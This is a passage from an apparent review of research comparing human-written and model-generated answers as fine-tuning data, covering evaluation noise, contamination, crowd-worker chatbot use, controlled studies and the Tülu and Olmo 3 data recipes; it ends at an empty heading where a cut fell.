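The three 70B scores have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. By that estimate, a 3-point gap between two single runs could easily be due to chance, though three runs are too few to measure the spread well. The Institute kept its best run as the final model, which is reasonable for a product. But in a comparison, using the best of several runs for one dataset and a single run for the other would favor the first dataset even if the two were equally good.

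The limited number of test questions also adds uncertainty. Wang and colleagues used 200 of GSM's 1,319 questions, so a score of 40% has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Their combined mixture's two-point lead over the human mixture amounts to four questions. On AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a margin of about 3.5 points. Several training runs reduce the error from variation between runs, but only more questions reduce the error from a small test set.

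### Test questions that come through the generator

If a generator has trained on a public benchmark, it may reproduce the benchmark's problems or solutions in the data it writes. The student then scores well on material it has effectively already seen. Wang and colleagues could not rule out that ChatGPT or GPT-4 had trained on significant portions of their tests. Private tests can also leak. Lyu and colleagues point out that using a company's model as a judge means sending it the test questions, and that developers often generate training data with such models. HREF keeps its 4,258 test questions private and uses a judge that runs locally.

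Public training data often overlaps with benchmarks. While preparing Tülu 3, the Allen Institute removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset because it matched questions in the MATH benchmark. Removing overlapping material from the whole mixture slightly lowered performance.

The Institute's check looked for shared runs of eight tokens in the prompts only. If the human and model answers were written for the same prompts, such a check would give identical results for both, and it would miss a memorised solution in the generator's answer. Researchers should therefore search the answers too. Better still, they can use test questions written after the generator's training ended. Pombal and colleagues used only coding problems dated after 4 January 2025 to limit this risk.

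### Chatbot text in human datasets

Crowd workers earn more per hour if a chatbot does the writing. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The researchers trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries and on summaries people had written before ChatGPT existed. It labelled 33% to 46% of the 46 new summaries as model-written, depending on the confidence threshold. It labelled all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything as human.

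A larger study the following month gave similar results. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific, another crowd-work site, had used a model. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 more workers. Estimated use was 27.6% without any measures and about 16% when they asked workers not to use a model and made copying difficult. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used one was unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 caught by the strictest checks admitted it. The workers were summarising text, which is easy to hand to a chatbot, so these rates may not apply to other kinds of writing.

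Crowd workers have continued to submit model-written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 had seen model-written ones, and six of those 44 had kept some without any special treatment. The true share who received such answers may be higher, because they are difficult to detect. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) reports prohibiting AI use, blocking known browser agents and flagging workers who copied text, but acknowledges that no protocol can fully prevent AI use.

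When human writers secretly use chatbots, the difference between human and model data usually looks smaller. If a third of the "human" answers come from a model and the effect is proportional, a true gap of 3 points will appear as 2. Text written before ChatGPT's release is less likely to contain chatbot output, and for newer text, researchers can record keystrokes and pasting.

### Careless human writing

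Human answers can be poor even when workers don't use a chatbot. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled human kept 31.2% of the key terms in the original abstract, compared with 40.1% for those labelled synthetic. Among the summaries labelled human, those by workers who had been asked directly not to use a model kept fewer key terms than the rest. This was the only significant effect among several that Veselovsky and colleagues tested, so it may not replicate.

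These results come from people paid about £10 an hour to summarise medical research, so they are weak evidence of what a doctor with a free afternoon could write. As the gap between Dolly and Open Assistant showed, one group of writers cannot represent human writing in general. A study should report the writers' expertise, pay, time and instructions, and whether anyone reviewed their work. It should also filter the human and model answers equally strictly, because comparing the best of several model answers with a person's only draft also measures the effect of filtering.

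### Checking an invented claim

Suppose a laboratory reports that model-generated answers beat human-written ones by 3 points. It trained a 70B base model once on 10,000 answers from crowd workers and once on 10,000 answers from a commercial model to the same prompts. Across ten tests, the average score was 60.0 with the human answers and 63.0 with the model answers. The gap was 20 points on one test, a win rate judged by the same commercial model. It was 5 points on the coding test, and the gaps on the other eight tests added up to 5.

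| Check | Invented finding | Average gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Control for answer length | The win-rate gap falls from 20 points to 10 | 2.0 |
| Use a panel of other judges, checked against human ratings | The win-rate gap falls from 10 points to 6 | 1.6 |
| Tune the training settings for each dataset | The human-data student's average rises by 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Search the answers for test problems | Without the leaked problems, the coding gap falls from 5 points to 1 | 0.9 |
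| Look for pasted chatbot text | Workers pasted 30% of the human answers, and replacing them widens the gap | 1.3 |
| Train each student three times | The gap stays the same, with a margin of error of about 3 points | 1.3 ± 3 |

The margin in the last row assumes that scores vary between seeds as much as they did for Tülu 3 70B. The true gap could be from about 2 points in favour of the human answers to 4 points in favour of the model's. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 15 runs for each dataset. Scores varied much less at 8B, where three runs for each dataset would give a margin of about 0.3 points. The laboratory could therefore repeat the experiment on a smaller model with less compute, although the result might not carry over to 70B.

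The laboratory also needs to check how the writers worked. If they spent three minutes on each answer for a flat fee, it should collect a second set from people with more time and a reviewer. If training on that set raises the score by 2 points, the 1.3-point gap came from hurried work.

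## The same questions answered by people and by models

Reasoning and code problems suit same-prompt comparisons because a program can check the student model's final answer, which avoids the biases of judge models. Several benchmarks also include human-written worked solutions, so researchers only need to collect the model's. In most of these experiments, the student did better after training on the model's solutions than on the human-written ones, but researchers still dispute why.

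### A thousand problems, three sets of solutions

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, took up to 1,000 training problems from each of five benchmarks. GSM8K is the school mathematics test from the Tülu study. MATH has competition problems, of which they used only algebra questions with numerical answers. ECQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, each with a human-written explanation of the correct answer. MBPP and HumanEval problems require writing short Python programs, and these two benchmarks supplied only 374 and 82 training problems per run.

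GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the same questions without seeing the human solutions. On ECQA, they were given the right option but not the explanation. The researchers then trained two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, on each set of answers. The table shows the percentage of test questions each trained model got right.

| Test | Student | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4 answers | Claude answers |
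|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH algebra | Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
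| HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

Mistral gained 16 points more on GSM8K and nearly 10 points more on MATH from training on GPT-4's solutions than from training on the human ones. The human solutions raised its math scores by only about two points. Any explanation of the difference therefore has to cover why correct human solutions helped so little.

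Llama's results are much closer. Its MBPP score was 0.2 points higher with GPT-4's code than with human code, a difference of one problem in 500. Its HumanEval score was one problem lower with Claude's code than with human code. On MATH, GPT-4's solutions led by 2.4 points, or 18 of 752 questions.

Ren and colleagues also tested each student on tasks it had not trained on. Training on human MATH solutions lowered Mistral's GSM8K score from 41.3 to 26.4, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3. Llama, by contrast, scored higher on GSM8K after human MATH solutions (36.0) than after GPT-4's (35.0) or Claude's (31.7). Training on the human explanations in ECQA lowered Llama's GSM8K score from 35.0 to 13.2, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 37.9.

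### The familiarity hypothesis

Ren and colleagues propose that a model learns better from text that is already familiar to it, and that text from other language models is more familiar to it than text written by people. They measure familiarity by the model's perplexity on the answers before training. Mistral's perplexity was 4.5 on the human GSM8K solutions and 2.4 on GPT-4's. The figures were 5.8 and 2.2 on MATH, and 51.3 and 6.4 on ECQA. They suggest that language models produce similar text because their training data overlaps.

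Human and model answers differ in many ways besides perplexity, so one experiment tried to vary how familiar the answers were to the student model while holding their content fixed. GPT-4 paraphrased its own solutions, and the student's perplexity was measured on both versions. The more predictable version of each answer went into one training set and the less predictable version into another. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the low-perplexity set and 54.7% with the high-perplexity set. On MATH, the corresponding scores were 30.3% and 23.1%. The experiment was repeated with Claude's answers, with Llama as the student, and on ECQA. The low-perplexity set gave the higher score in all 12 comparisons, though in one the difference was only 0.1 points.

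This is good evidence that wording matters, though a paraphrase can also garble a calculation. But it leaves much of the gap on GSM8K unexplained. The high-perplexity paraphrases were less familiar to Mistral than the human solutions (a perplexity of 5.6 against 4.5), yet the student trained on them scored 11 points higher than the one trained on the human solutions. Familiarity could account for more of the gap on MATH, where the high-perplexity paraphrases had a perplexity of 4.7, closer to that of the human solutions, and the scores were only 2.5 points apart.

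Ren and colleagues ran another test without a stronger model. They showed Mistral two of its own correct answers and asked it to rewrite the human solutions in the same style. They kept the rewrites that still ended in the right answer, which was 74% of them for GSM8K, 91% for ECQA and 24% for MATH. Mistral scored 51.0 on GSM8K when trained on the restyled solutions, compared with 43.4 when trained on the originals, even though the restyled set was smaller. Its ECQA score was one point higher with the restyled solutions. On MATH, it scored 19.6% when trained on the 240 remaining rewrites, compared with 17.4% when trained on the human solutions to the same problems.

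The last test started from the student's own drafts. Correct drafts went into the training set unchanged, and GPT-4 corrected the wrong ones while changing as few words as possible. In one problem, James sends a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the student has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. The student counted two letters a week instead of four and got 312 pages. GPT-4 fixed the count and the total, 624, and left "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" in place.

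Training on these minimally corrected drafts worked about as well as training on GPT-4's own solutions. Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K, 31.4% on MATH and 40.9% on HumanEval after training on the corrected drafts, compared with 59.7%, 30.2% and 36.6% after training on GPT-4's solutions. It did almost as well when trained on corrected drafts from Llama, with 54.7% on GSM8K and 29.7% on MATH, which fits the idea that models share a style. GPT-4 still supplied the corrections, and it often left errors in.

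### Right answers from bad reasoning

Self-distillation trains a model on answers it has written or reworded itself, so those answers are as familiar to it as possible. The usual safeguard is to filter by the final answer. For example, *Beyond Human Data* (2023) sampled 32 solutions to each MATH problem, checked them against the known answers, and used training on human solutions as the baseline.

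Ren and colleagues had Mistral attempt each problem five times and kept one correct attempt if there was one. After training on these attempts, Mistral scored 25.7% on MATH, compared with 20.6% after training on the human solutions. Its GSM8K score was about the same with either kind of data, at 44.9% with its own solutions. On ECQA, it did worse after training on its own correct answers, scoring 58.6%, compared with 68.0% after training on the human explanations.

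When the researchers read the ECQA answers, they found that many had reached the right option through unsound reasoning. This is easy with multiple choice, because a model guessing at random among ECQA's five options would pick the right one at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. It is much harder to reach the correct number in an algebra problem by luck.

Model solutions in mathematics can also reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, read ten model solutions with correct final answers and judged four to be fundamentally flawed. In one, a counting problem about choosing courses, the model counted some programmes twice and missed others but still got the correct total of nine. Of ten solutions with wrong final answers, they judged six to have only minor problems.

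The researchers then deliberately trained student models, all of them base models, on wrong answers. Google's Gemma-2-27B attempted each training problem 64 times, and the researchers built one training set from its correct solutions and another from its incorrect ones. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Test | Human solutions (%) | Model solutions, right answer (%) | Model solutions, wrong answer (%) |
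|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29 | 38 | 40 |
| MATH | 17 | 23 | 19 |
| MBPP (code) | 22 | 29 | 26 |

Model-written solutions that all ended in a wrong answer were better training data than correct human ones. The two-point difference on MATH is only ten questions, and Chandra and colleagues report the highest test accuracy reached during training, which inflates every score. The GSM8K gap is too large for either issue to matter much. The benefit of model-written data also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B could already solve 53% of the MATH questions before any fine-tuning and gained little there, but on MBPP it scored 28% after training on human code and 47% after training on correct model code.

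Sound reasoning still matters. Chandra and colleagues had the generator write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed them with its correct solutions. The 2B student's MATH score was 18% when a quarter of the solutions were flawed, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. The student's loss at the start of training was between 0.55 and 0.59 for every mixture, well below the 0.86 for human solutions. Text can therefore be familiar to a model and still make it much worse. The ordinary wrong solutions seem to have helped because most of their steps were right.

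### More detail, cleaner format or better reasoning

A simpler explanation is that models spell out more steps. GPT-4's MATH solutions averaged 329 tokens, while the human ones averaged 163. In a problem about the distance between two points, the human solution puts the numbers straight into the formula and gives the result. GPT-4's solution states the formula in general terms, names the points, substitutes the numbers and simplifies line by line.

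Ren and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 for even more detail. Step-by-step solutions averaging 452 tokens lowered Mistral's MATH score from 30.2% to 23.9%. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions but kept their wording, the solutions averaged 484 tokens and the score was 22.3%. More detail is therefore not always better, although going from 163 tokens to 329 may still have helped. Detail is a weaker explanation for the code results. On MBPP, the corrected Mistral drafts averaged 64 tokens, while the human programs averaged 72. The student scored 35.4% with the corrected drafts and 27.6% with the human code.

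The step-by-step result is also hard to explain with the familiarity hypothesis. Mistral's perplexity on those solutions was 2.25, almost the same as its 2.20 on GPT-4's ordinary ones, yet the score fell by six points.

Format probably explains part of the GSM8K gap. The human solutions in GSM8K repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, a notation meant for a calculator program, and Ren and colleagues print an example that still contains it. Chat models rarely write this way. Removing only the notation would be an easy control.

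GPT-4 and Claude were also told to restate the human solutions in their own words while keeping the logic, to separate the effect of the wording from that of the reasoning. If the models' reasoning explained the benefit, these rewrites should have done little better than the originals.

| Training answers for Mistral | GSM8K (%) | MATH algebra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 43.4 | 20.6 |
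| Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 | 47.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4's own solutions | 59.7 | 30.2 |
| Human solutions reworded by Claude | 61.4 | 24.2 |
| Claude's own solutions | 58.6 | 27.7 |

GPT-4's rewording recovered the whole gain on MATH but less than a quarter of it on GSM8K. Claude's recovered the whole gain on GSM8K and about half of it on MATH. The human reasoning was evidently good enough in the two cases of full recovery, but the experiment does not explain why the two models succeeded on opposite tests. Perplexity does not predict the pattern well, since GPT-4's successful MATH rewrites had a higher perplexity under Mistral than its own solutions (3.5 against 2.2).

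Chandra and colleagues also had a model paraphrase human MATH solutions without adding details. The score rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma-2-2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma-2-9B, which did better with the paraphrases than with fully model-written solutions (34%). They attribute the gains to familiarity, but the perplexity they report fell only 3%, from 4.00 to 3.87, which seems too little to produce gains like these. The paraphrases may have tidied the layout or made steps more explicit in ways that barely affect perplexity.

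*Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about using the student model's weaknesses to guide which new problems a model writes, but it starts with a comparison of three training sets of 1,000 examples: original questions with original answers, the same questions with model answers, and new questions with model answers. Replacing only the answers gave large improvements on all four of the researchers' tests, which they attribute to better formatting and good step-by-step reasoning. Some of the original answers had no reasoning steps. One of the datasets, a logic test called ProntoQA, was itself generated by a program, so only part of this comparison is between people and models.

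Kessler and colleagues' training set-up is fairer than most because they searched for the best learning rate, number of passes and adapter size separately for the original and the synthetic data, and averaged three runs. For the easier MATH problems, the best learning rate was 100 times lower for the original data than for synthetic questions and answers. Such a low rate changes the model very little, so training on the human solutions may have worked best when the model learned as little as possible from them.

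Each of the rival explanations accounts for only some of the results. Paraphrasing and restyling changed scores while the solution stayed the same, so wording clearly has an effect of its own. But perplexity is too crude a measure to show how much of the human–model gap comes from wording.

### Measuring familiarity by the student's own style

Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), two of whom were on the original team, later found in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* that padded, repetitive answers get low perplexity because each sentence makes the next easy to predict. On ECQA, Mistral's perplexity was 4.9 for deliberately redundant answers and 5.6 for good direct ones, even though Mistral would hardly ever write the redundant kind unprompted.

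Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, shows the student a sample of its own writing before it scores a candidate answer. The student first answers every question in a small sample. To score a candidate answer $a_i$ to question $x_i$, the researchers put the student's own answer to the next question, $s_{i+1}$, in the prompt, with an instruction to follow its style. They then calculate perplexity as usual over the candidate's $n$ tokens:

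$$\text{self-aligned perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid x_i, s_{i+1}, a_{i,<t})\right)$$

The answer to a different question conveys the style without giving away the solution. An answer that is fluent but unlike the student's own writing now gets a higher score. The researchers average the scores over about 50 questions for each method of generating answers, then use the method with the lowest average to produce the full training set.

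On GSM8K with Mistral, ordinary perplexity was lower for Claude's direct answers (1.96) than for step-by-step ones (2.09), but training on the step-by-step answers gave higher accuracy (62.7% versus 59.2%). Self-aligned perplexity ranked the two correctly, with a lower value for the step-by-step answers (2.26) than for Claude's direct answers (2.45). Across 16 tasks and three student models, choosing training data by self-aligned perplexity gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% averaged over all the ways of generating answers and about 63.5% from always using Claude's direct answers.

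The gains are small, and the measure's rankings correlated at only 0.42 with the true rankings on tasks where extra training data made a difference. This suggests that style is one influence among several. The main finding also held for newer student models, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, with three runs each. On GSM8K, MATH, ECQA and MBPP, written-out human solutions were less effective than model ones. Where a dataset offered only the correct label, training on that label sometimes beat training on model explanations, but it also did more harm to the student's performance on other tasks.

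### Long reasoning traces

The solutions discussed so far are a few hundred tokens long. Since late 2024, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 have produced traces of thousands of tokens, in which they try an approach, detect a problem and start again. People rarely write down their thinking this way, so researchers had to create suitable human data.

For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues recruited former competition mathematicians, now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 hard problems and record their thinking in detail. A reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solved the same problems, and the researchers picked one correct trace per problem, roughly as long as the human ones. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set and tested it on 256 recent competition problems, averaging over 64 attempts.

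The volunteers revised their solutions three times to make them more useful as training data. They added headings such as "But wait..." where an approach failed, then a section working through special cases. In the last version, they put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people tend to write up a solution after they know how it ends.

| Training data | Examples | Average length (tokens) | Accuracy (%) |
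|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ traces | 50 | 3,444 | 19.3 |
| Human, first version | 50 | 2,679 | 5.5 |
| Human, with headings | 50 | 2,840 | 5.0 |
| Human, with special cases | 50 | 3,088 | 3.9 |
| Human, in order of discovery | 50 | 3,171 | 4.5 |
| Last human version, edited by a model | 50 | 2,591 | 7.8 |
| The same, edited with QwQ examples as a guide | 50 | 1,367 | 10.0 |
| Traces from an ordinary chat model | 2,499 | 1,162 | 12.3 |

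Showing the base model 20 QwQ traces in its prompt, with no training, gave 5.4%, and none of the human versions did noticeably better. The revisions didn't help either. The writers were skilled and had plenty of guidance, so careless work is an unlikely explanation.

Du and colleagues ruled out several other explanations by altering the QwQ traces. Shorter traces, averaging 2,421 tokens, still gave 19.7%, so being slightly shorter did not put the human solutions at a disadvantage. Traces with wrong final answers gave 21.2%. Deleting the ten most common phrases like "but wait" left the score at 18.7%, which may explain why adding such phrases to the human solutions did not help.

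They suspect that the volunteers' styles varied too much for a model to learn a stable pattern from 50 examples. Results improved after a model edited the human solutions, which fits this explanation, but the editing also removed repetition and shortened the text. Training on 50 solutions by a single volunteer would test this more directly. Familiarity is another possible explanation, because QwQ and the student both belong to the Qwen family. But it can't fully explain the result, because the ordinary chat model was also a Qwen model, and training on 2,499 of its traces gave much worse results than training on 50 from QwQ.

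The result comes from one student model and one small set of problems. When Du and colleagues repeated the QwQ training with the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, neither learned to reason at length from the 50 traces. *Hint Tuning* (2026) gives some further evidence that familiarity matters in long reasoning, though it used no human data. Its student models did markedly better after training on their own traces than after training on those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

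## What open training recipes kept and dropped

Some developers publish their training data along with their models, which shows which human-written answers they still trained on and sometimes what happened when they left a dataset out. People wrote roughly half of the answers in the first Tülu mixture. In the Allen Institute's later recipes, the number of human-written answers fell a little, while the number of model-written answers grew about eightfold.

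Commercial developers were already moving away from hired writers. In its July 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta said it had set aside millions of third-party examples in favour of 27,540 demonstrations from its own paid annotators. Its researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's and found the model's often competitive. Meta shifted its annotation effort to preference data, for which people choose between two answers. Nvidia went further with Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. Over 98% of the data for its assistant training was synthetic, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples, half of them demonstrations. In both reports, the developers explain a decision they had already made, and neither decision rested on a controlled comparison like those in the previous section.

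### Tülu 2 and the smaller mixture

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced the first Tülu's data mixture and changed its base model from LLaMA to Llama 2. They also added a second training stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The new mixture had about 100,000 fewer examples than the old one. In a blog post also called *Camels in a changing climate*, Ivison (2023) says the team made it smaller because studies such as LIMA had suggested that a few good examples were enough, and because a smaller mixture cost less to train on. The team cut back parts of the original data, including the FLAN research tasks. Meanwhile, other groups had improved the data they distilled from strong models, using methods such as Evol-Instruct, in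 which a model rewrites prompts to make them harder.

Tülu 2 scored much higher than the first Tülu, but changing the base model alone gave a large boost. Ivison warns that training on GPT-written answers and then using GPT-4 as the judge may inflate the scores. As a check, the team entered its largest DPO model in Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers, and it earned the same rating as a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

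DPO did little harm to most capabilities, except on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test. Ivison thinks the likely cause was a lack of multilingual data in both training stages. The next version of Tülu added multilingual data from Aya, which became its largest source of human-written answers.

### The rule in Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) generally kept a prompt's existing answer if a person or a frontier model such as GPT-4o had written it. If a weaker model had written the answer, or if the prompt had none, they generated a new one with GPT-4o, except for one set of Python problems, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved. They also removed empty answers and answers that mentioned language models or their developers.

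Four of the sources contain mostly human work:

| Dataset | Examples | Share of 939,344 | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | 7,132 | 0.8% | volunteers |
| No Robots | 9,500 | 1.0% | paid expert workers |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | 9.6% | researchers who compiled older language tasks |
| Aya | 100,000 | 10.6% | speakers of many languages, who wrote new answers or edited existing ones |

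Open Assistant and No Robots, the two human-written general chat sets, make up 1.8% of the mixture. Adding FLAN and Aya brings the human-written share to at most 22%, because people edited some of Aya's answers rather than writing them from scratch. The developers also wrote answers to 24 fixed prompts by hand and included each answer ten times.

Counting examples overstates how much of the training signal comes from people. Tülu 3's loss weights every token equally, so longer answers count for more, and in the first Tülu study ShareGPT's answers were more than 11 times as long as FLAN's. If WildChat's answers are about as long as ShareGPT's, its 100,000 conversations contribute roughly 13 times as many answer tokens as FLAN's 89,982 examples.

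The rule uses authorship as a stand-in for quality, so it replaces a mediocre model answer but keeps a mediocre human one. Lambert and colleagues did not compare the human answers with GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. They could have done so by generating new answers to the 16,632 Open Assistant and No Robots prompts and retraining. The results on mathematics and code in the previous section suggest that training on the new answers might have worked better, though the results could differ for chat prompts.

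Developers also dropped some datasets because of concerns about consent and licensing. ShareGPT had given the best average score of any single dataset in the first Tülu study, but people had posted those conversations without agreeing to their use in training. Lambert and colleagues therefore replaced it with WildChat, whose licence is clear. They also rejected HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT.

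They compared the new mixture with the Tülu 2 mixture by training base models from the Llama 3 family on each. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the average score over 12 tests rose from 48.3 to 60.1. The score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as writing exactly three paragraphs, rose from 42.3 to 72.8, and the score on MATH rose from 14.0 to 31.5. TruthfulQA fell slightly, from 49.4 to 46.8. The human-written share is lower than in the first Tülu, but the new mixture is also larger and was designed to target the skills in the tests, so these gains can't show that lowering the human-written share helped.

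### Four removals

Lambert and colleagues then retrained the 8B model four times, each time without one group of datasets. Tülu 3 used only the WildChat conversations in which GPT-4 gave the answers. The persona datasets contain synthetic problems in mathematics, coding and precise instruction following. To vary the problems, the developers asked GPT-4o to write each from the viewpoint of one of about 250,000 invented people, such as a machine learning researcher.

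| Data removed | Examples in the group | Average | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MATH | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.1 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| WildChat | 100,000 | 58.9 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 95.2 |
| Safety data | 111,000 | 58.0 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 74.7 |
| Persona data | 285,000 | 58.6 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 93.9 |
| Mathematics data | 334,000 | 58.2 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 93.5 |

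Each removal lowered performance on the skill that the removed data was meant to teach. The averages fell by 1.2 to 2.1 points, more than the 0.3-point spread between training runs at this size.

The 19-point fall on IFEval is the largest effect of removing the persona data, partly because that data resembles the test. The developers wrote 33 example instructions by hand to cover IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint, and GPT-4o produced nearly 30,000 more like them. General chat data contains few such requests, whether people or models write the answers.

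The mathematics results show that removing one dataset can understate its value when other data teaches similar skills. Removing the persona data, which included about 220,000 mathematics problems, raised GSM8K by 0.6 points and lowered MATH by only 1.4. Removing all the mathematics data lowered them by 12.1 and 8.0 points. The 114,000 problems from other sources had evidently taught the model much of the same material as the persona problems.

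Removing WildChat from the training data lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.4% to 7.5%. Lambert and colleagues take this as evidence that diverse real-world data is valuable. But removing WildChat removes GPT-4's answers as well as the users' prompts, and the judge in AlpacaEval 2 is a version of GPT-4. The experiment can't show how much of the drop came from losing the prompts, losing the answers, or the judge's preferences.

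None of the four removals took out Open Assistant, No Robots, FLAN or Aya, so the recipe doesn't measure what any human-written dataset contributed. Removing Open Assistant and No Robots, which together make up 1.8% of the mixture, would probably have changed the average score very little. Removing WildChat, which makes up 10.6%, lowered the average by 1.2 points. If the effect were proportional to size, removing the two smaller datasets would lower it by about 0.2 points, which is within the spread between runs. FLAN and Aya are large enough for a removal to be informative, though Aya would also need multilingual tests.

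The developers did not replace the removed examples with other data, and they found separately that the model improved on average as the mixture grew, so part of each loss may come simply from training on less data. They also measured the losses only after SFT, not in the finished model. Preference tuning later raised the 8B model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.4% to 33.5%, over four times the effect of removing WildChat, and might have hidden or reversed the losses.

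### Olmo 3

The Allen Institute's next recipe, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses separate SFT mixtures for its Think models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and its Instruct models, which answer directly.

The Think recipe kept prompts from Open Assistant and Aya but replaced the answers with new ones from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, including its reasoning. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, answered most of the mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts. The experiment with former competition mathematicians had shown that human-written reasoning traces were an unpromising alternative.

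For Instruct, the developers replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. A year earlier, Tülu 3 had kept GPT-4's answers in WildChat because they came from a frontier model. Instruct includes almost exactly the same number of examples from Open Assistant, FLAN and Aya as Tülu 3, apparently with their original answers.

| Recipe | Total examples | Open Assistant, Dolly and No Robots | The same plus FLAN, CoT and Aya |
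|---|---|---|---|
| First Tülu (2023) | 491,000 | 50,000 (10%) | 250,000 (51%) |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | 16,632 (1.8%) | 206,614 (22%) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | 7,132 (0.3%) | 197,100 (9%) |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | 2,268,468 | 0 | 0 |

Between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct, the broader human share fell from 22% to 9%, almost entirely because the developers added model-written data. The only human-written set they dropped was No Robots, most likely because it has a non-commercial licence and they filtered out data with such licences. Over the same period, they increased the number of WildChat prompts from 100,000 to 302,406.

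Even the Instruct model was trained on more than two million model-written answers before these human-written ones, since the developers started its training from the Think model after SFT. They did this because it raised the average score of an intermediate version from 44.5 to 47.8.

*Olmo 3* also comes closer than Tülu 3 to measuring how useful the human-written sets are. The developers took a base mixture of 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one category at a time, and trained an earlier model, OLMo 2, on each combination. These are some of the results for the Instruct data.

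| Data added | Average of 8 tests | BBH | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.0 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| Aya | 29.1 | 28.2 | 31.4 | 4.9 | 60.3 |
| FLAN | 30.3 | 35.0 | 34.7 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| Instruction following | 30.7 | 24.7 | 42.2 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| WildChat | 30.9 | 30.7 | 32.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |

FLAN improved the reasoning and mathematics scores by about five points each and left the chat score unchanged, much as it had in the first Tülu study. WildChat more than tripled the chat score and changed the others by at most about two points. Aya made almost no difference to the average, but it was included to improve writing in other languages, which none of the eight tests measures. The base mixture came from an earlier recipe and may already have contained some of the same data, in which case the table understates how much the additions help.

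In a similar experiment for the Think model, adding Aya's prompts with DeepSeek R1's answers raised the average from 39.2 to 41.9 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 19.0 to 30.2. The two Aya experiments differ in more than the answers, however. The base mixture for Think contained only the OpenThoughts3 reasoning data, so almost any chat data would have helped with AlpacaEval, and the starting model was different too. A proper test would add Aya's prompts to the same base mixture twice, once with the original answers and once with R1's.

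Using other models' outputs required extra filtering. The developers removed reasoning traces that were cut off, were too repetitive, contained many Chinese characters or reflected Chinese political values. They also removed answers that named other developers, since a student model trained on them may identify itself as another developer's product.

Imitating stronger models eventually stopped helping the Think model, and further SFT on traces from Qwen3 32B made it worse. The same traces were useful in DPO, where the developers paired each one with a much poorer answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They call this delta learning because the student learns from the difference between the two answers, neither of which has to be better than what the student could write itself. Models wrote both answers in each pair, so this later stage added no human answers either.

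### Instella-MoE

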